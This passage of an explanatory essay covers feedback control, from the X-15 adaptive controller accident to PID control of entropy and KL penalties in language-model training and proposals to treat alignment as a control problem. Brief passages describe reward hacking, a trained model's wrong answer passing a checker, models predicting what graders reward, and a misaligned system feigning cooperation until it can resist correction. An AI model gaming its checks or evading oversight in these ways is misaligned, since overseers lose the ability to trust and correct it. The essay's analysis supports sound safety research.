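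This happens because the optimisation compares controllers only within the model, where m is exactly 1. A controller that also worked at m = 1.1 would score slightly worse at m = 1, so it is not chosen. Doyle suggested designing the estimator as though the system had extra noise, which gives up some optimality in the hope of a better margin. Unlike reward hacking, where the objective is faulty, Doyle's controller fails even when the objective matches exactly what the designers want, because the model of the system is slightly wrong.

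### An aircraft that tuned its own gain

If nobody knows the right gain in advance, a controller can adjust it during operation. The X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, needed this more than most aircraft because its tail surfaces had little effect in the thin air at the top of its flights, and their effect grew quickly on the way down. Pilots selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

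NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a set size. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) write the quantity that drove the gain as

y = |filtered control signal| − threshold

where the filter picks out the frequencies at which instability would appear. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when no sign of instability was present.

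This worked well on most of the system's 65 flights, and it damped oscillations earlier than a fixed gain did during re-entry. But the size of the filtered signal was only a proxy for closeness to instability. Electrical noise and sharp movements of the pilot's stick could look like oscillation and drive the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide an oscillation and let the gain rise too high. In the worst case, a command too fast for the actuators saturated the electronics, which masked the signals that the gain changer used. The controller then raised its gain past the critical value, and the loop became unstable.

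On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes what happened. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Meanwhile, the aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams lost the automatic damping in pitch and roll. He then reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to oscillate, moving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

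Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also think Adams could probably have prevented it by switching off the adaptive system when he took manual control. But they trace the accident back beyond the runaway gain, to a failure to test the experiment's equipment before flight and a lack of warning from the aircraft's instruments and ground control. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to that date in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew.

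Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in a simulation, in which one control surface lost 80 per cent of its effect. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun, and the adaptive gain oscillated, although the aircraft never recovered from the spin as the real one did. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It calculates how much of the error comes from actuators at their limit and adapts only to the rest:

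error used for learning = total error − error due to saturation

Anti-windup follows the same principle, since it also stops a controller from accumulating an error that the actuator can't correct. The new controller completed the simulated flight, but a simulation of one kind of failure can't establish Dydek and colleagues' claim that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely.

### A controller that stops learning

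Some adaptive controllers learn a model of the system instead of adjusting a single gain. A common design, certainty equivalence, picks the model that best fits the data so far and then acts as though that model were true. Borkar and Varaiya (1979) proved in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* that, with finitely many candidate models, the controller settles on one that correctly predicts the results of the actions the controller then takes, though the model may be wrong about every other action.

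Suppose a system follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise, where x is the error and u is the correction. The controller minimises the average of x² + u², which penalises both large errors and large corrections. It has two candidate models of the system.

| Model | a | b | Best correction | Effect of u = −0.618x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | −0.618x | Average next error is 0.382x |
| True | 0.5365 | 0.25 | −0.168x | Average next error is 0.382x |

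If early noise makes the wrong model look more likely, the controller applies u = −0.618x. From then on, it observes only the combination a − 0.618b, which is 0.382 in both models. Both therefore predict the same data, and the wrong model keeps its lead for ever. With noise of variance 1, the average loss is 1.62 per step, compared with 1.36 for the best correction.

The cost doesn't reveal the error either, because the wrong model also predicts 1.62. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) explains why the surviving model is never too optimistic about the best achievable performance. The model correctly predicts the result of its own policy, which is the best available policy according to the model, and the true optimum is at least as good as that result. If a model were too optimistic, the controller would try its policy,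 get a worse result than predicted and stop favouring that model.

This is premature convergence. It also occurs when a policy stops sampling full solutions to a programming task and so gets no data on how well they score. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning agents that learn a model of their environment, where the model and the policy can be consistent with each other and still be suboptimal.

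Borkar and Varaiya's theorem shows which end points are possible, but not how often a controller gets stuck. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* (2018) proved, for a related learning problem, that the estimates have a positive probability of settling at a point where new data add no information.

### Persistent excitation and its price

The standard solution is persistent excitation, which means varying the inputs enough throughout learning to make all the relevant models distinguishable from the data. In the example, the controller could add a small random amount to each correction. It would then apply different corrections u to the same error x, and could estimate b from the differences in the result.

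The added variation makes control worse while it lasts. Let s² be its variance and T the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the variation adds about T·s² to the total loss. The squared error of the estimates is about 1/(T·s²), and acting on them for T steps adds about 1/s².

| Variance s² | Cost of the variation, T = 10,000 | Cost of wrong estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
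| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The best variance is 1/√T, which gives a total cost of about 2√T. The average cost per step is then about 2/√T, which falls slowly as T grows.

Some systems avoid this loss. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) calls a modelling error invisible if it does not change the data collected under the best controller, and harmless if it has no significant effect on the loss from acting on the model. If corrections are not penalised in the example, the best correction is −(a/b)x. An error that doubles both a and b is then invisible but harmless, because a/b stays the same. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) proved, under certain assumptions, that the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of T if every invisible error is harmless, and with √T otherwise. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants,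 these are about 9 and 100. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) explains why the extra loss grows with √T in most problems of this kind. When corrections are penalised, some invisible errors change the best policy, so the controller has to identify a and b separately.

Optimism is a way to explore without random variation. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed favouring models with better predicted results, which offsets the bias towards pessimistic ones. In the example, this would shift the choice towards the true model, which has a predicted cost of 1.36. Mete and colleagues explain that the preference must keep growing, but more slowly than the amount of data, or it would outweigh the evidence. They proved that with a version of this method, the extra cost grows only logarithmically in systems with finitely many states and actions. The method still requires trying actions that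 look promising, and some of them will turn out badly.

Exploration can also be dangerous in a physical system. The variance that lets a controller learn fastest may wear out an actuator or shake an airframe. The MH-96 used its own small, constant oscillation as a test signal to detect the highest safe gain. This method required keeping the aircraft close to instability, and it failed when slack or saturation hid the oscillation.

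## Can feedback control steady training and preserve a model's alignment?

Feedback control can hold a measured quantity, such as entropy or KL divergence, near a chosen value during training, and several working systems do this. It is much less clear whether feedback can preserve alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend), because a controller needs a measurement to act on, and nobody has a reliable one for alignment.

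### A thermostat for entropy

The Tencent researchers behind *EntroPIC* control entropy much as a thermostat controls temperature. The error is the measured entropy minus a chosen target, and at every step the software computes

α = Kₚ × (current error) + Kᵢ × (sum of all earlier errors)

where Kₚ and Kᵢ are the proportional and integral gains. Training multiplies the advantage of each successful answer by 1 + α and that of each failed answer by 1 − α. Reinforcing successful answers usually lowers entropy and penalising failed ones usually raises it, so a negative α pushes entropy up.

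Suppose the target entropy is 0.1 and entropy has been at 0.06 for the last 200 steps. The current error is −0.04, and the earlier errors add up to −8. With the team's gains, Kₚ = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.01, α is (1 × −0.04) + (0.01 × −8) = −0.12. Successful answers now count 0.88 times as much as usual, and failed ones 1.12 times.

The final version adjusts only tokens that the model gives a probability above 95 per cent. This kept training steadier than adjusting all tokens or those above 50 per cent. Clip-Cov also acts on selected tokens, but it has no target entropy, so it can't bring entropy back to a chosen level.

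For on-policy training, in which every update uses fresh rollouts, the team proved that proportional control is enough. Each step multiplies the entropy error by 1 − C·Kₚ, where C measures how strongly α affects entropy, so the error shrinks to zero if the gain Kₚ is small enough. But the proof assumes that entropy stays constant once it reaches the target and α is zero. Ordinary training often keeps lowering entropy, which is the reason for using a controller.

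With such a drift, proportional control stops short of its target, like the heater that could never quite reach 20 °C. If C is 0.5, Kₚ is 1 and training lowers entropy by 0.01 per step, entropy settles 0.02 below the target, where the correction cancels the drift. An integral term removes this gap because it can supply the needed α of −0.02 even when entropy is at the target. The team's proof for off-policy training, which reuses rollouts from a slightly older policy, does include a drift and reaches the same conclusion. In their off-policy runs, only the version with an integral term held entropy at the target.

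They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics for about 2,000 steps, which took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, and averaged the scores over six tests.

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one success in several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| On-policy GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy, proportional term only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
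| Off-policy, both terms | 54.7% | 73.2% |

The on-policy scores come from each method's best checkpoint. In a separate comparison of targets, training for 2,000 steps with the same target of 0.1 gave 57.4 per cent for average accuracy and 72.5 per cent over several attempts. The latter is slightly below GRPO's score, so the gain in average accuracy is better supported than the gain over several attempts.

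In the same comparison, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered average accuracy from 57.4 to 56.0 per cent but raised the chance of at least one success from 72.5 to 75.5 per cent. The controller can hold either target, but its users have to decide which is better.

The team also switched the controller on late in a GRPO run, just before entropy would have collapsed. Entropy settled at the target and accuracy improved. Unlike the temporary entropy bonuses that Jia and colleagues tried, this controller stays active until training ends.

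A test on a smaller reasoning model is harder to interpret. After the model trained on mathematics with EntroPIC, its score on a programming test rose from 28.3 to 40.9 per cent, while two other models built from the same base scored 0 and 0.36 per cent. Those models used different training recipes, so entropy control may not explain the difference, and their near-zero scores could come from badly formatted answers.

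### Steering the KL penalty

Controllers of this kind are as old as the training of language models on human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same KL penalty but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let the penalty's strength β vary:

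error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target KL is 8 and the measured KL is 12, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reused the rule with a gain of 0.2, which doubles the maximum rate.

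This rule behaves like integral control, although Ziegler and colleagues called it a proportional controller. Each update multiplies the previous β, so the logarithm of β adds up all the past errors. Integral control on its own tends to oscillate.

### Why penalties oscillate

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied this problem in robots that must earn reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions, below a limit. The standard approach subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ as training proceeds (this λ is a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and not the sharpness):

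new λ = λ + Kᵢ × (cost − limit), but never below zero

The penalty weight λ keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, and the cost falls well below the limit. λ then shrinks, and the robot's cost rises again.

A simplified version shows why a proportional term helps. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and suppose the cost falls at a rate a for each unit of λ above the level that would hold it steady. With integral control alone,

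acceleration of x = −a·Kᵢ·x

which is the equation of a pendulum without friction. Adding Kₚ·x to the penalty gives

acceleration of x = −a·Kᵢ·x − a·Kₚ·(speed of x)

and the new term acts as friction. If a, Kᵢ and Kₚ are all 1, each full swing is less than 3 per cent as large as the one before. Learning usually supplies some friction of its own, but often too little. In most of the tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot courses with hazards, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot or oscillate under the standard rule.

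A proportional term removed most of these swings and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising Kᵢ could also remove them, but then λ jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. A derivative term, which reacts only when the cost is rising, prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

A large penalty can destabilise learning by making the updates too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the objective by 1 + λ, so that at λ = 9 the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9. When they also matched the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, scaling rewards up or down tenfold barely changed the learning curves.

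*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought the adjustable multiplier to language models. One learned model scores each answer for reward, and another scores it for harm. The method estimates the current level of harm from a moving average, which reduces noise but adds delay.

*Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, applies all three PID terms to the KL penalty. The target KL is 0.15 per token, with a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20. A cap on the accumulated error prevents windup, and the derivative term stays off for the first 100 steps. Each update multiplies the previous β, as in the rule of Ziegler and colleagues, so the effects of the updates accumulate. The derivative term responds to changes in the error, and these changes add up to the error itself, so the term in effect supplies the proportional action that damps swings. The paper reports that PID control settles faster and overshoots less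 than a purely proportional update.

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) combines two control loops. The fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain, and the slow loop uses a smoothed KL to limit long-term drift.

### Letting the reward set the limit

*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) describes a run in which an adaptive KL controller relaxed the penalty because its estimates of KL divergence were negative. True KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate from a small sample can be. Between steps 1,400 and 1,550, the estimate rose from −0.09 to 2.89 and the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

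SAFE penalises only KL above a threshold, and a PID controller moves that threshold according to how fast the reward improves:

error = (improvement in smoothed reward per step) − 0.001

The threshold rises when the reward grows faster than the target rate, allowing the policy to move further from the reference model, and falls when progress stalls. The penalty is also stronger when entropy is low. Two critics give a deliberately pessimistic estimate of future reward.

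In a comparison on a three-billion-parameter model, SAFE's average reward over 2,000 steps was 0.725, against 0.689 for PPO. Over the last 50 steps the two were almost equal, at 0.729 and 0.726. The main difference was steadiness, since PPO's reward twice dropped by more than 20 per cent and SAFE's never did. Maity reports an extremely small p-value for the difference in average reward, but the test compares individual training steps, which depend on one another, so it is weak evidence of how a repeat of the experiment would turn out.

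Steadying KL may also have made the critics' loss less stable. An earlier version, with a simpler KL controller and the same pair of critics, reduced swings in KL, but the critics' loss spiked 1,256 times, compared with 28 times under PPO. The full version had 435 spikes.

The target rate is questionable too. Improving by 0.001 per step would raise the reward by 2 over the run, but the reward never exceeded 0.75. Once the reward levels off, the error stays negative even if the policy is healthy, and the integral term drifts towards its lower limit.

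Tying the threshold to reward is riskier if the reward is flawed. A policy that finds a hack gains reward quickly, and the controller then lets it move further from the reference model. Maity suggests that the pessimistic critics may partly protect against reward hacking, but the reported comparison includes no independent score that could show this.

### A steady reading of the wrong thing

All of these controllers hold a number near a target, but none can detect when the number measures the wrong thing or the target is bad.

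A sample answer printed in *EntroPIC* shows how much a well-controlled run can miss. The question concerns the function

f(x) = (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k) / x

and asks for the sum of the three positive values of k for which f reaches its minimum at exactly two points. The trained model gave the values 46, 72 and 122, citing an analysis "not shown here due to complexity". For positive x, the correct values are 8, 32 and 200. Both sets add up to 240, so a checker that compares only the final number gives the answer full marks. The paper presents this answer as an example of exploratory reasoning. Holding entropy at 0.1 does nothing to stop training from reinforcing such an answer.

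Ziegler and colleagues met a similar problem with human judges. Their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the judges preferred these summaries even to ones written by humans. Some judges may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warned that satisfying the judges doesn't show that their ratings capture what people care about. Keeping the KL exactly on target would not have revealed the problem either.

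### Correcting course instead of aiming perfectly

In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, a February 2025 blog post, Beren Millidge proposes using feedback control to keep AI models aligned. The post covers models that keep learning after release and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Much earlier thinking assumed that developers must give a self-improving system exactly the right values before the process starts. Millidge compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing a perfect launch angle. Turbulence and uneven thrust would push the rocket off course whatever the angle, but a rocket that can measure and correct its course doesn't need a perfect launch angle.

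Suppose each round of self-improvement multiplies a model's deviation from its intended values by 1.1 and adds a new error of 0.01. A correction after each round subtracts 0.55 times the deviation measured at the start of the round.

| Deviation at the start | After 50 rounds, uncorrected | After 50 rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 129 | 0.022 |

Millidge's core argument is that even a perfectly aligned model will go wrong without correction, and that a poor start hardly matters if the model is corrected and begins in a region where corrections still work. Millidge thinks some current models, such as Claude, may already be in that region.

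The proposal needs the same parts as any feedback loop. The sensors would be behavioural tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability tools that examine a model's internal workings. In principle, these could measure almost everything, since developers can read every weight and activation. The actuators would be further training, direct edits to the model, or steering, which adds a chosen signal to its activations. Engineers don't need to understand exactly how an actuator works, but they must know which way it changes the model's behaviour. They must also define a set-point and a way to measure distance from it.

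Delay can destabilise this loop, as it can any feedback loop. In the example, the same correction still works when the measurement is two rounds old, but when the measurement is three rounds old, the deviation swings back and forth and grows. Millidge points out that developers, unlike rocket engineers, can pause the process after each round until the tests are finished. If a round takes weeks, people can take part in the loop.

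A small feedback loop already exists for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a safety critic predicts how harmful the training is likely to be. Training puts one weight on learning the new task and another on staying close to a reference model, and the two always add up to 1. Higher predicted harm shifts weight towards the reference model. The protection depends on the critic, because the weights don't shift in response to a harm it fails to detect.

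### Is there anything to measure?

The strongest objection in the comments on the post is that alignment has neither a clear set-point nor a reliable sensor. The commenter argues that if developers had a reliable sensor, they could follow a gradient to the set-point and would not need control theory. An unreliable sensor is subject to Goodhart's law, and a controller can be no better than the feedback it gets.

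The claim about gradients goes too far. Following a gradient is itself a feedback loop, and control theory was developed to handle sensors that provide no gradient and report late, as a human audit does. The point about Goodhart's law is harder to answer, and it holds even if nobody trains on the sensor directly. Suppose a misaligned version of a model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, and the developers keep retraining until a version passes. If all the versions are misaligned, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. A model that can predict what its graders reward, like the late versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested, could do far better than chance.

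Millidge's post treats sensors and set-points as open questions and says that full observability will probably require major advances in interpretability. It does not address what happens when training or selection works against the sensor.

Another commenter doubts that control theory adds much while nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement, and calls it a framework at best. Millidge's argument already answers part of this, since simple controllers often work with crude models, provided the system stays near a point where small pushes have predictable effects. A further comment disputes that condition on the grounds that self-improvement proceeds in finite jumps, and that a model that crosses a capability threshold may behave in ways earlier trends didn't suggest.

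One commenter disputes the picture of growing deviations, saying that pessimists expect the first system to have the wrong goals already and to cooperate only because it is too weak to do otherwise. A behavioural sensor would then detect almost no deviation in every early round, and the feedback loop would have nothing to correct until the system was strong enough to resist correction. The commenter thinks this outcome is unlikely. They also expect more than 80 per cent of feedback control to consist of human oversight and using AI to align its successors, both of which researchers had already proposed.

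### From analogy to equations

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should use control theory formally, with explicit states, measurements and guarantees. Perrier says that results about particular models are hard to generalise, and that the field has no systematic way to work out how different safeguards affect one another.

To address the second gap, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training, behaviour and rewards up to public policy. Each layer has its own measurements and means of control. The stack is meant to show how layers interact. For example, careless preparation of training data can undermine a safety filter on the model's outputs.

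A toy model of two layers shows what the formal approach would look like:

new weights = weights − correction + noise

score = c · weights + noise

The score could be a measure of toxicity, and c lists how much each weight contributes to it. Given a target and a penalty for making corrections, standard LQG theory yields the best estimator and controller. This is more than an analogy, because the designer must specify what the system measures, what it can change and how uncertain each part is.

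The toy model assumes that c and the ideal weights are known, but alignment researchers have neither. Developers can already read a model's actual weights exactly, so they don't need to estimate them. The example is fragile even under its own assumptions. If the weights change only through corrections and noise, repeated scoring gives information about only one combination of them, and with more than one weight, uncertainty about the other combinations can grow without limit. Doyle also proved that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margin.

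Perrier answers the objection of intractability by pointing to methods built for uncertainty, such as stochastic and robust control, and argues that approximate models can still give useful safety bounds. Perrier also responds to the objection from Goodhart's law, arguing that the law applies to every method that optimises something and that robust control and game theory offer ways to plan for the worst case. Such methods guard against errors up to a stated size. Someone has to supply that size, as with the angle θ in the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, and nobody yet knows how to do so for the gap between a measured score and what people want.
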